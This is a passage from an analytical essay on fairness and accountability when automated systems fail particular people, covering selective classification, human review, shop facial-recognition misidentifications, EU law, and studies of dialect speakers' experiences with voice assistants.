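Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, propose a remedy based on a condition called sufficiency. It requires that once the model's score is known, a person's group gives no further information about the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | score, group A) = P(Y = 1 | score, group B)

The researchers prove that removing the least confident answers must raise accuracy in both groups if confidence matches accuracy at every level in each group, so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence, for example, are right 90 per cent of the time. The system in the table does not meet this condition, because its confident answers about group B are right less often than its less confident ones.

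The training method for such a model fits a separate predictor for each group on a shared set of features. It penalises the features whenever a group's own predictor does better than one picked at random from all the groups. This pushes the model towards features that mean the same thing for every group. The paper reports smaller disparities on four datasets, including those for the hair colour, comment and X-ray tasks.

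Sufficiency ensures that accuracy improves for every group, but it does not equalise the improvement or how often people have to wait. It also does not protect people whom the score misses. Suppose 1,000 patients have no chest tube, and the model gives 800 of them a 5 per cent chance of fluid and 200 a 30 per cent chance. If both figures are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated and 100 patients are ill. It sends the 200 to a doctor and confidently clears the 800, including 40 who are ill.

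When base rates differ between groups, sufficiency also generally rules out equalised odds, as *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) notes. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) explains that even when scores are calibrated, using a single threshold for everyone usually violates sufficiency, so the decisions are not equally reliable across groups. For example, a system might flag everyone who scores above 50 per cent. If the flagged people score about 90 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in the other, about 10 per cent of the flags will be wrong in the first group and about 40 per cent in the second.

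Shah and colleagues consider full sufficiency too difficult to achieve in many cases, and propose matching only the average outcome and its spread at each score. Both versions depend on past data. A group with 30 past cases is too small to check whether a 90 per cent score is right 90 per cent of the time, and a wholly new kind of case has no past data.

### Whether a human reviewer fixes the problem

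Passing the difficult cases to a person does not always solve the problem, although organisations often assume it does. Suppose a perfect reviewer handles all 125 cases that the system in the table declined. Group A's final accuracy rises to 96 per cent (960 of 1,000) and group B's to 75 per cent (75 of 100). The gap is 21 points, slightly wider than it was before abstention and review. The system made most of its group B errors with high confidence, so the reviewer never saw them.

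Real reviewers also make mistakes. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave people AI advice on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, using two sets of court records, and on identifying people's professions from short biographies. Some cases were like the AI's training data and some were not. For example, an AI trained on older defendants might give advice about younger ones.

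On familiar cases, people with AI advice tended to do worse than the AI alone in every task. On unfamiliar defendants, they occasionally did slightly better than the AI. They were also less likely to accept wrong advice about unfamiliar defendants than about familiar ones. These results are encouraging for human review, but the gap between people with advice and the AI alone may have narrowed partly because the AI performed worse. In the biography task, however, people agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, so reviewers can't be relied on to become more sceptical when a case is unusual.

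The researchers also let some participants change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. Participants found the advice more useful with this feature, but their decisions did not improve. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to fixate on age and race and made more mistakes when they overruled the AI. Reviewers' satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it improves their decisions.

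A reviewer needs to know when the system is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study how people learn this. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they pressed a button to get the right answer instead. Accepting therefore paid off only if Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

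Players gradually learned Marvin's weaknesses. One player faced a version of Marvin that was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and only later realised that colour did not matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first half of the game. Players did better when a simple rule described Marvin's errors, and generally worse when objects had more features.

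The players had favourable conditions for learning. They found out at once whether they had been right, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless work. A caseworker who handles 20 files a day would see a type of error that affects one file in 1,000 about once every ten weeks, and might never learn the true outcome. The organisation should therefore tell reviewers about known weaknesses instead of expecting them to discover each one.

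Workload and rules also limit what reviewers can do. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on a two-year study inside a US child welfare agency. Caseworkers collected information about families, entered it into algorithms and used the results in critical decisions. When the tools worked badly, decisions became inconsistent, and caseworkers had to repair the damage on top of their ordinary work, with little time and few resources. One simple tool did lead to better outcomes. It supported caseworkers' own decisions within an approach that took families' trauma into account, but the agency had to invest heavily in making it work. The study covers one agency, so it cannot show how common these problems are, but it does explain why a formally independent reviewer may be unable to act independently.

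### Shoppers whom nobody would answer for

Recent cases from British shops show what can happen when a person does check the system's output. Many retailers use cameras that compare customers' faces with a watchlist of suspected thieves and alert staff to a match. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how three staff approached Warren Rajah in a Sainsbury's supermarket in London. One looked back and forth between a phone and his face, then nodded to the others. They told him to leave and took his shopping, without explaining why.

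The alert had been about someone else. Sainsbury's said this was "not an issue with the facial recognition technology in use", and the supplier, Facewatch, also blamed human error in the shop. To establish that he was not on any watchlist, Rajah had to send his passport and a photograph of his face to Facewatch, a company he had never chosen to deal with.

In April 2025 staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75. Security footage of his visit three weeks earlier showed him paying for a £7 packet of cat treats. Facewatch again blamed human error. The camera may well have recognised Long correctly, because he had been in the shop before, but the accusation attached to his face was false. A more accurate camera would have identified him more reliably without correcting the accusation.

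TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*, published in October 2026, reported more such cases and a "dizzying lack of clarity about who is to blame". One man became afraid to enter shops after Home Bargains wrongly accused him. Tech Times UK's *'I Was Scared To Go Into a Shop'* (2026) adds from the investigation that staff reportedly stopped a woman after the system identified people walking in behind her. At a meeting in the House of Commons, the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked whether one case involved a software fault, an honest mistake by a shop worker or something else, but nobody seems to have established which.

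An accusation can be wrong because a shop put an innocent person on the watchlist, because the software matched the wrong face, or because staff approached the wrong customer. A supplier that measures only matching errors could count Rajah's and Long's cases as successes. The retailer and the supplier can each defend their own part of the process, while the customer, who has no access to the alert, the watchlist or the footage, has to find out which part failed.

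We cannot tell from these individual stories how often alerts are wrong, but the number of people exposed to such systems is growing. Sainsbury's is introducing facial recognition in 200 stores. Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) reports that Tesco plans to use a version that searches recorded images rather than checking customers as they enter.

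A better arrangement would make the shop answerable to the customer, whoever caused the error. The shop chose the supplier, hires the staff, and is the only party the customer has met. It could correct the record first and then work out with its supplier who was at fault.

### What the person is owed

A person whose case the system cannot handle needs four things from the organisation.

The first is notice that an automated system was involved and that it may have failed. Sainsbury's displayed signs with QR codes at the entrance of one London store, but people at the Commons meeting said such notices gave too little information once a dispute arose. A customer also cannot learn from a general notice at the door that the system has just flagged them.

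People also need a reason specific enough to respond to. A customer who is told "You matched a watchlist entry for a theft on 8 April", rather than just "You are barred", can produce a receipt. The organisation should also say which stage failed, or that it does not know.

Reviewers need the authority, time and evidence to change the result. Managers can test this by adding some cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. If reviewers almost never overturn a decision, either the system is rarely wrong or the review is a formality, and this test can show which. Reviewers should also see a random sample of the system's confident decisions, because some of these are wrong and the system does not refer them for review.

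Finally, the fallback route should be no slower or less dignified than the automated one. If an app opens an account in ten minutes and the alternative is a branch appointment in two weeks, the people the app rejects still receive a worse service. In the earlier example, a two-week wait for declined cases would add an average of 1.4 days for group A and 3.5 days for group B. People should be able to choose the fallback at the start, without first failing several times or describing a medical condition to a stranger. The Indian court's order to keep paper-based identity checks helps only if branches still have staff who know how to do them.

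It may be impossible to decide every case in the same amount of time. A bank, for example, can't carry out a careful human check in ten seconds. But it can keep an existing account open during the check, pay the customer's extra costs, and avoid treating the request as a sign of fraud.

### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that when a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception to the rule, and impose the harm only if confident enough that they are not. A review after something goes wrong is not enough, they say. Every rule learned from data fits some people badly, and nobody can list those people in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. High average accuracy therefore does not show that the rule suits a particular person.

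A person may be an exception because people like them are rare in the data, the model is too simple, the population has changed, or the data omit a relevant fact. A detector can therefore miss an exception whose data look ordinary. For example, an admissions model that uses only grades and degree subjects will overlook relevant work experience, even if thousands of applicants have it.

Whether a decision respects the right depends on harm, individualisation and uncertainty. Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. More information helps, but it can also leave fewer past cases that resemble the person. Some uncertainty always remains because the outcome depends on future events. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of confining a newborn for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder, which no amount of information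 available at birth could justify.

The right to be an exception differs from a right to have errors corrected. A judge who decided sentences by tossing a coin would sometimes reach the correct result, but would violate every defendant's right to be an exception. A careful decision can respect that right and still turn out wrong. The difference matters when nobody can observe the error, as when a defendant is refused bail and can never prove that they would have come to court.

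The argument has a precedent in US law. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that a court must consider an offender's character, record and circumstances before imposing a death sentence. Cen and Raghavan contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after consulting a risk score whose method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge, partly because he could have denied or explained the information behind the score. Cen and Raghavan argue that this placed an enormous burden on him, because he would have had to verify the data used to train the model.

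They would require organisations to justify a rule on all three factors before using it. For later disputes, they suggest a procedure modelled on US employment discrimination law. The person affected by a decision first shows that it neglected one of the factors. The organisation can answer that a change would have required significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The person can then win by proposing a workable alternative.

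One objection is that everybody would claim to be an exception. Cen and Raghavan answer that disliking a decision is not enough, and that a rule can respect the right while making some mistakes. This is partly persuasive, but many people would still have to bring a claim before anyone could reject it, and people with lawyers would succeed more often.

Cases where both choices may cause harm are harder. If a child welfare agency gives a parent the benefit of the doubt, a child may suffer. The proposed procedure allows for harm to others, but it starts with a presumption that protects the person the decision is about. Cen and Raghavan leave measuring harm to other work, so the theory gives little guidance in these cases. It works much better for decisions about benefits and bank accounts, where an organisation can usually absorb the cost of waiting.

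The right is also technically difficult to apply, because it requires an accurate estimate of uncertainty and models are often overconfident about the people it should protect. An organisation would have to rely on other evidence, such as how many similar people it has tested the system on and whether a detector flagged the case.

Exceptions can bring back the inconsistency that rules were meant to reduce. American legislators, for example, introduced mandatory minimum sentences partly to make punishment fairer and more predictable. Wider discretion also leaves more room for prejudice, so an organisation that grants exceptions should record its reasons and compare them across groups.

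Cen and Raghavan also assumed in 2022 that most data-driven rules cannot consider a fact that is not among their fixed inputs. Language models have weakened both this assumption and the theory of street-level algorithms.

The right is most useful as a duty to check before doing harm. Michigan's averaged wages would easily have failed such a check.

### What European law requires

| Provision | What it requires | When it applies |
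|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions made solely by automated means, with a right to human intervention in many cases | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can effectively oversee, override and stop | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and faults | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
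| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role in a significant decision and of the decision's main elements | Uncertain before December 2027 |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

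The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an organisation can add a person to the process and argue that the article no longer applies. EU data protection authorities have advised that a token reviewer does not count. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Staff in British shops make the final decision to approach a customer, so a rule of this kind might not help someone like Rajah, even though the review was poor.

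The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and biometric identification. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The EU delayed the duties partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply.

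Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 14 and 15, and the original Act had it start on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the postponement covers the provisions that define the legal framework for those systems. A person who demands an explanation under it before December 2027 may therefore face a dispute about whether the right applies yet.

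The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Without such data, an organisation can't check whether abstention is making its system worse for a minority.

Article 14 has a special rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is a much stronger safeguard than having one employee compare a face with a picture on a phone. The rule will not bind shops in Britain, which is outside the EU. It also would not have helped Byron Long, since two careful reviewers could both have confirmed that he was the man on the watchlist.

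## Measuring the effect on the people a system fails

A speech recogniser can mishear two callers equally often but affect them differently. One repeats the request and forgets about it, while the other starts to wonder whether something is wrong with the way they talk. Error rates don't measure this difference, so a team that wants to know how its system affects people has to ask them, watch what they do, or run an experiment.

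| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | What people think of a system, and whether their opinion changes | Whether the opinion is justified, or what they will do |
| Record of behaviour | Retries, overrides and giving up | Why people acted as they did, or whether they had a choice |
| Diary | What happened, how it felt and what the person did next | How common the experience is |
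| Controlled experiment | Whether failures cause a change in people | How large the effect is in daily life or after months |

### Trust questionnaires

The questionnaire researchers use most often to measure trust in AI dates from 2000 and was written for automation in general. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) prints its 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive".

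Many researchers reverse the answers to the negative statements and average all 12 answers into one score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The ratings fitted two scores, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single score. The same person can have a good deal of both.

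Suppose a bank asks customers about its automated telephone line. One customer has no strong opinion and answers 3 to everything. Another gives the positive statements 5, because the line usually works, and the negative ones 6, because its last mistake sent the rent to the wrong account. Reversing turns the 3s into 5s and the 6s into 2s, so the single scores are

(7 × 3 + 5 × 5)/12 = 3.8 and (7 × 5 + 5 × 2)/12 = 3.8

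The two customers would look identical to the bank. The seven trust statements also include "I am familiar with the system", and someone who has struggled with a voice menu every week for a year may well agree with it.

A shorter questionnaire is easier to use at the end of a phone call. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* compared the full version with a three-statement version. The short version gave average scores of 2.66 for a poorly performing system and 5.22 for a good one, against 3.45 and 5.05 for the full version, so it detects a large difference in performance at least as well. But with only three statements, it is hard to score distrust separately.

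*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses a scale that separates performance trust (for example, whether the system is capable and consistent) from moral trust (whether it is considerate or has integrity). This distinction is useful here because a customer whom an identity check rejects every time could truthfully call the check consistent but inconsiderate. People who answer a question about a program's integrity may be thinking of the company behind it, so a team should ask about the company separately.

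*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) points out that a trust score, high or low, does not by itself show that a person has good judgement. Someone who distrusts a recogniser that gets a third of their words wrong is probably right. Teams should therefore not aim simply to raise trust scores, because a reassuring voice might do that without correcting any errors.

### What people do

Researchers seldom observe behaviour directly. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in unsettlingly humanlike agents, counted 46 studies that relied only on what people reported and 7 that inferred trust from decisions or actions.

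People's behaviour can show whether they rely on a system when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured this. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose two people each get 100 answers from a chatbot, 80 of them right. One accepts 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and the other accepts 60 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Both accept 76 per cent of the answers, but the second person accepts 80 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects a quarter of the right ones.

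Recordings can capture what happens after a failure. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, collected 2,552 interactions over four weeks from 15 people aged 66 to 94 who used smart speakers at home. Their device kept recording for ten seconds after each interaction, so it caught people's immediate reactions and attempts to recover, which a log ending at the smart speaker's reply would have missed.

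Continued use is poor evidence of trust when people have no alternative. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. A claimant who has to phone an automated voice line to get paid will keep phoning. Suppose 95 per cent of callers in each of two dialect groups still use the line after a year. The agency then offers a keypad menu, and 10 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other switch to it. Until then, the agency could not have known how many in the second group were just putting up with the voice line. The alternative has to be about as quick, or people will stay with the voice line to avoid a queue.

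### Two weeks of diaries

People can record small irritations in a diary before they forget them. For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African American users of voice technology to keep a diary for two weeks. They chose the participants from 1,865 people who had answered a screening survey, balanced the group by age, gender, income and education, and paid each participant $150.

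The study had five parts. Participants first described what worked, what didn't, and whether they ever changed the way they talked. Over the next five days they reported on at least three uses of voice technology, with short videos. They then described a bad experience and re-created it on camera. Finally, each carried out a set task, such as sending a message or getting directions to a shop.

When errors occurred, 23 of the 30 participants felt frustrated, 15 felt angry and 10 felt anxious. Six said the errors made them think of their race, and six of where they came from. One participant thought the system's makers had in mind "the standard middle-aged white American, which I am not". Another objected to having to "change how I speak and who I am".

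Of the 30 participants, 28 had changed how they spoke so that the technology would understand them, for instance by speaking more clearly or avoiding slang. More than half were bothered by having to do this, and five felt self-conscious. Fifteen of the 28 who answered thought they had to adjust because the technology does not understand people of their racial group, four were neutral, and nine disagreed, eight of them strongly.

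We cannot infer from these figures how most African American users feel, because the researchers accepted only people who already believed that errors happened because of the way they speak. The study also had no comparison group, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that some errors, such as calling the wrong contact, may be just as common for everyone. They go too far when they suggest that participants blamed their race rather than the system, since by the researchers' own count most participants blamed the technology and only five blamed the way they had spoken.

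The diaries are much better evidence of what one error can lead to. One participant had an awkward conversation after their phone called the wrong person, and wanted the assistant to say the name aloud before dialling. A count of misheard words would not have shown the embarrassment or how to prevent it.

### How people change their speech for a device

The diary keepers reported changing their speech, but the study did not measure how. Cohn, Mengesha and colleagues (2024) measured such changes in an experiment, reported in *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*. According to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), 19 Black adults who had had trouble with voice technology asked a series of questions as if to a voice assistant, then to someone they knew, and then to a stranger. In the 153 recordings, they spoke more slowly and varied their pitch less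 when addressing the assistant.

The participants only imagined the assistant, so no error prompted their adjustments. Cohn suggests that people have a set "mode" for talking to technology. The adjustments also showed no link to how often a person reported errors. This fits a general habit, but with 19 people the experiment could reliably detect only a strong link.

People whom recognisers do not often mishear slow down too. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* found that both age groups drew out their words and raised their pitch when they talked to a smart speaker. Researchers would have to give speakers of several dialects the same task to learn whether speakers of African American English adjust more than others. They would also have to look at what people change, since speaking slowly is much less of a burden than suppressing a dialect.

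Such adjustments, which linguists call accommodation, can make a service look better in a company's records than it is. Suppose a speech recogniser handles 70 per cent of requests in a caller's natural speech and 90 per cent when the caller adapts. If everyone adapts, the logged success rate is 90 per cent. To find the rate for natural speech, the team has to ask the same people to make the same requests both ways.

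### An experiment with identical errors

Black users may feel worse because recognisers make more errors with their speech, or because the same error means something different to them. Diaries cannot separate these two explanations for the distress. Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, did so by giving Black and white participants identical errors.

The researchers recruited 108 regular users of voice technology, 54 Black and 54 white, through Craigslist pages for five American cities. Participants believed they were helping to improve a new voice assistant, but a researcher on the Zoom call chose each reply from a script, and software read it aloud in the voice of a woman speaking white American English. They randomly assigned people to an assistant that failed on 5 of its 14 responses (35.7 per cent) or on 1 of 14 (7.1 per cent).

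The version with many errors failed to understand requests for the weather, a restaurant and the winner of a Grammy award. It also played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's, and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. Afterwards the participants rated the assistant and filled in standard questionnaires about their mood, self-consciousness and self-esteem.

| Average rating of the assistant | Many errors | Few errors | Difference |
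|---|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 4.46 | 5.30 | −0.84 |
| White participants | 5.06 | 4.77 | +0.29 |

The fall among Black participants was statistically significant, and the small rise among white participants was not. That contrast alone would not prove that the groups reacted differently, because one result can fall just inside the threshold and the other just outside it. The proper comparison is between the two differences, which are 1.13 points apart. With 27 people in each of the four cells, the standard error from the published standard deviations is

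√((1.14² + 0.48² + 0.68² + 0.94²)/27) = 0.33

The likely range for the gap is therefore about 0.5 to 1.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Black participants who encountered many errors were also more self-conscious than those who encountered few, and had less positive mood and lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their social groups. White participants showed little difference on most measures. Their individual self-esteem was also lower when they encountered many errors, but the difference was significantly smaller. Wenzel and colleagues had also predicted that Black participants would have more negative feelings, such as anxiety, but their summary of the results mentions only a reduction in positive ones.

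### What the identical errors establish

Both groups heard the same script, so the frequency of errors cannot explain why they reacted differently. Wenzel and colleagues attribute the difference to what a misunderstanding means to the person. They compare the errors to microaggressions, everyday slights that may be unintentional but remind people of prejudice against their group. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants*, Wenzel hypothesizes that such experiences build up, so that each further one does more damage. A direct test would have to check whether people who have often been misunderstood react most strongly.

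In real use the two effects add up, because speech recognisers have also made more errors with Black speakers. Equalising the error rates would remove one source of harm but might leave the other.

The experiment has several weaknesses. With 27 people per cell, a comparison within one racial group had only about a 70 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers planned for. The participants were Craigslist volunteers with an average age of 26, paid $15 for a video call, and they may differ from other users. The researchers measured them only once, straight after a short session, so the experiment does not show how long the effects lasted.

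The script may have made the errors more hurtful than usual. The researcher told participants beforehand that the assistant "accurately hears everything you say to it", which suggests that any misunderstanding is the speaker's fault. The researcher also asked them not to repeat a failed request, whereas at home they could have tried again and perhaps succeeded. Both groups received these instructions, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the effects could be smaller in ordinary use.

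The error rate is also less realistic than it appears. The researchers based it on the 35 per cent word error rate for Black speakers, but a misheard word does not always make the whole response wrong.

The white participants' ratings are puzzling, because one would expect anybody to prefer an assistant that sets the timer correctly. Perhaps they found the mistakes amusing, or doubted that the assistant was real. The researchers tested for such doubt in a pilot but not in the main study. A larger replication should check this, and could also vary the kind of error. Mercurio, Baughan and Ma (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, sorted 199 reported failures into 12 sources. Hearing "I don't understand what you are saying" may well hurt more than hearing the wrong song, but Wenzel and colleagues' participants heard both kinds of error.

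### Later studies, and the people they miss

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, the largest of the more recent studies, Liang and Wassink (2026) questioned 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. About 54 per cent reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion when they used speech recognition, and 27 per cent felt self-conscious about their speech. One participant in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". Another, in Tucson, knew that failures were not their fault but always began by asking what they had done wrong.

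The share who felt self-conscious ranged from 17 per cent in Atlanta to 44 per cent in Tucson. But the Tucson figure is 11 of 25 people, and the researchers recruited some of the Atlanta group at a conference of Black engineers, so the gap may not reflect a real difference between the communities. The study also had no comparison group of mainstream speakers. After a failure, 83 per cent repeated the request, which was the most common response, but most people would probably do the same.

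Half the participants said they stop using the technology when it fails. Liang and Wassink describe this as complete discontinuation, but every participant also reported using voice technology regularly. Some must have given up on one task or device and kept using the technology for others. A survey should ask what people stopped using and for how long.

Participants still had some faith in the technology. About 81 per cent expected it to understand them at least three-quarters of the time, and 76 per cent were willing to give voice samples to improve it. The first figure may reflect what people feel they are owed more than what they predict, but both answers fit the finding that trust and distrust can exist together.

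The people worst affected may be missing from all these studies. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the people who stutter in its survey did not use voice-based AI at all. Those who did use it complained that assistants stop listening during a pause or a block (when a speaker cannot get a word out). Mengesha, Wenzel and Liang and their colleagues all required participants to be existing users, so they would have excluded the 42 per cent.

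Even a recording of a successful request can hide a lot of effort. *Cripping AI* (2026) explains that a person who stutters can sound fluent by replacing every word they would block on. A speech recogniser could transcribe the result perfectly, and only the speaker would know that they had meant to say something else.

There is less evidence about chatbots. In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Black users of AI writing tools described both mixed and purely negative feelings, a distinction that a single satisfaction score would hide. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) measured people's distress and self-esteem before and after they tried to get a chatbot to produce harmful stereotypes about their own group. Their distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, and their self-esteem as group members fell by about half a standard deviation.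 Their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly.

This last result differs from what Wenzel and colleagues found. One possible reason is that openly prejudiced text is plainly the chatbot's fault, whereas a misheard request leaves it unclear who is to blame. Liang and Wassink cite research on women of colour at work in which ambiguous slights led to shame and self-blame, and obvious ones to anger. But the chatbot study's statistics imply that it had only about 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate fall in self-esteem. It also had no control group, so an unpleasant task might have raised distress whatever the chatbot wrote.

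### Before and after a fix

When a team corrects a system, it should measure the same people before the change, soon after it, and again some months later, because habits people formed to cope with the old system can persist. For example, one of Liang and Wassink's participants puts on a "white voice" for Siri, Apple's assistant, and might keep doing so long after it stops being necessary.

| What to measure | How | What a real improvement looks like |
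|---|---|---|
| Success in natural and adapted speech | The same people make each request both ways | Natural speech works as well as adapted speech |
| Effort | Count retries, and ask whether people changed their words | Effort falls among those who had to adapt most |
| Choice | Offer an equally quick alternative | Fewer people choose it because they expect to fail |
| Trust and distrust | Score them separately, by group | Distrust falls among people for whom errors fell |
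| Self-consciousness and blame | Ask soon after a failure | Fewer people blame themselves |
| Return | Contact people who gave up | Some try again and succeed |

The people affected should help choose what counts as success. In the survey on stuttering, people who stutter generally wanted a transcript of what they had intended to say, while speech therapists preferred one that kept every repetition. A fix that improved word-for-word accuracy could therefore suit the therapists but make the transcript worse for the speakers.

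The team also needs a comparison group. Suppose it gives a fix to a random half of the dialect speakers first, and their average distrust falls from 5.0 to 4.2. If distrust in the other half falls from 5.0 to 4.7 over the same weeks, the fix accounts for only 0.5 of the 0.8-point drop. Scores often drift back towards normal without any fix, particularly if the team first questioned people just after a bad experience.

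For averages, the number of people needed in each half is roughly

n = 2 × 7.84 × (standard deviation/difference)²

where 7.84 again allows for 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of half a point takes about 63 people with the fix and 63 without. Showing that the fix helps one dialect group half a point more than another takes about 125 in each of four cells, or 500 people, nearly five times as many as Wenzel and colleagues had. A team that can reach only a dozen people with a rare condition should ask them to keep diaries and report what happened to each, without claiming an average effect.

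## How distrust spreads, and what repairs it

People who see a system fail may stop relying on it, and people who only read about the failure may start to distrust other systems. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants' benefits and bank accounts were not at stake, so it shows the direction of these effects more reliably than their size.

### After people see an algorithm err

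Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked volunteers to predict how well business students had done, using details from the students' applications. A statistical model also made predictions about the same students. Before the real test, some volunteers saw how accurate the model's predictions were for 15 students, some saw how accurate their own were, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

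The model did better than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in this task, and almost twice as large when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Yet in each of the four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen the model outperform people, although in one study that difference could have been due to chance. Seeing a human make larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on the human.

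Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In the largest study, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. People who had seen the model's predictions expected about 15, which was closer. But they were wrong to prefer their own predictions, because people ranked only about two states exactly right.

Dietvorst and colleagues drew the cases at random, so the model's average record was a good guide to its next prediction. A system's average record is not a good guide for people its design left out. A caller whose accent a speech recogniser handles badly may be right to give up on it after two mistakes, even if it works very well for most callers.

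Later studies found conditions under which people keep using an algorithm that makes mistakes. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the aversion disappeared as the error people were told about became smaller. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts even slightly. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* confirms this and adds that giving people a say in what goes into the algorithm helps much less than giving them a say over its results.

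People also forgive an algorithm that visibly improves. Berger (2021), in *Algorithm Aversion and Demonstrating the Ability to Learn*, had 452 people forecast the number of calls to a call centre, gave them advice, and let them revise their forecasts. The measure was the weight they gave the advice:

weight = (revised forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

Someone who first guesses 5,000 calls, is advised 6,000 and settles on 5,600 has given the advice a weight of 60 per cent.

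| Average weight given to advice | From software | From a human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's record not seen | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Adviser seen making errors | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Adviser seen making errors but improving | 63.6% | 54.9% |

The software that improved made slightly larger errors on average than the software that did not, but people gave its advice much more weight. The difference between software and human after errors was only marginally significant. Berger excluded nearly three in ten of the people who finished, for reasons such as failing an attention check or answering unusually fast or slowly, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

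### From familiar cases to unfamiliar ones

Distrust can also spread from one use of a system to another. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) gave 300 people pictures that a simulated AI had labelled. Some pictures showed familiar things, such as a cat or a triangle. Others showed obscure animals, such as the kakapo, or shapes the researchers had invented, so participants could not tell whether those labels were right.

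Participants used the labels they could check to judge the ones they could not. Their odds of accepting the AI's label for an unfamiliar shape were 1.62 times as high when it had just labelled a familiar shape correctly as when it had just mislabelled one. If half accepted the label after a mistake, about 62 per cent would accept it after a correct answer. The result for animals was similar.

This habit works well if a system is about as accurate on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones, but often it is not. A benefits chatbot might answer ten ordinary questions correctly and then give bad advice to a grandmother who is raising two children under an informal arrangement. Its good record would make her more likely to follow the advice, whereas an obvious mistake about her postcode might have made her doubt it.

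### From one agency's algorithm to another's

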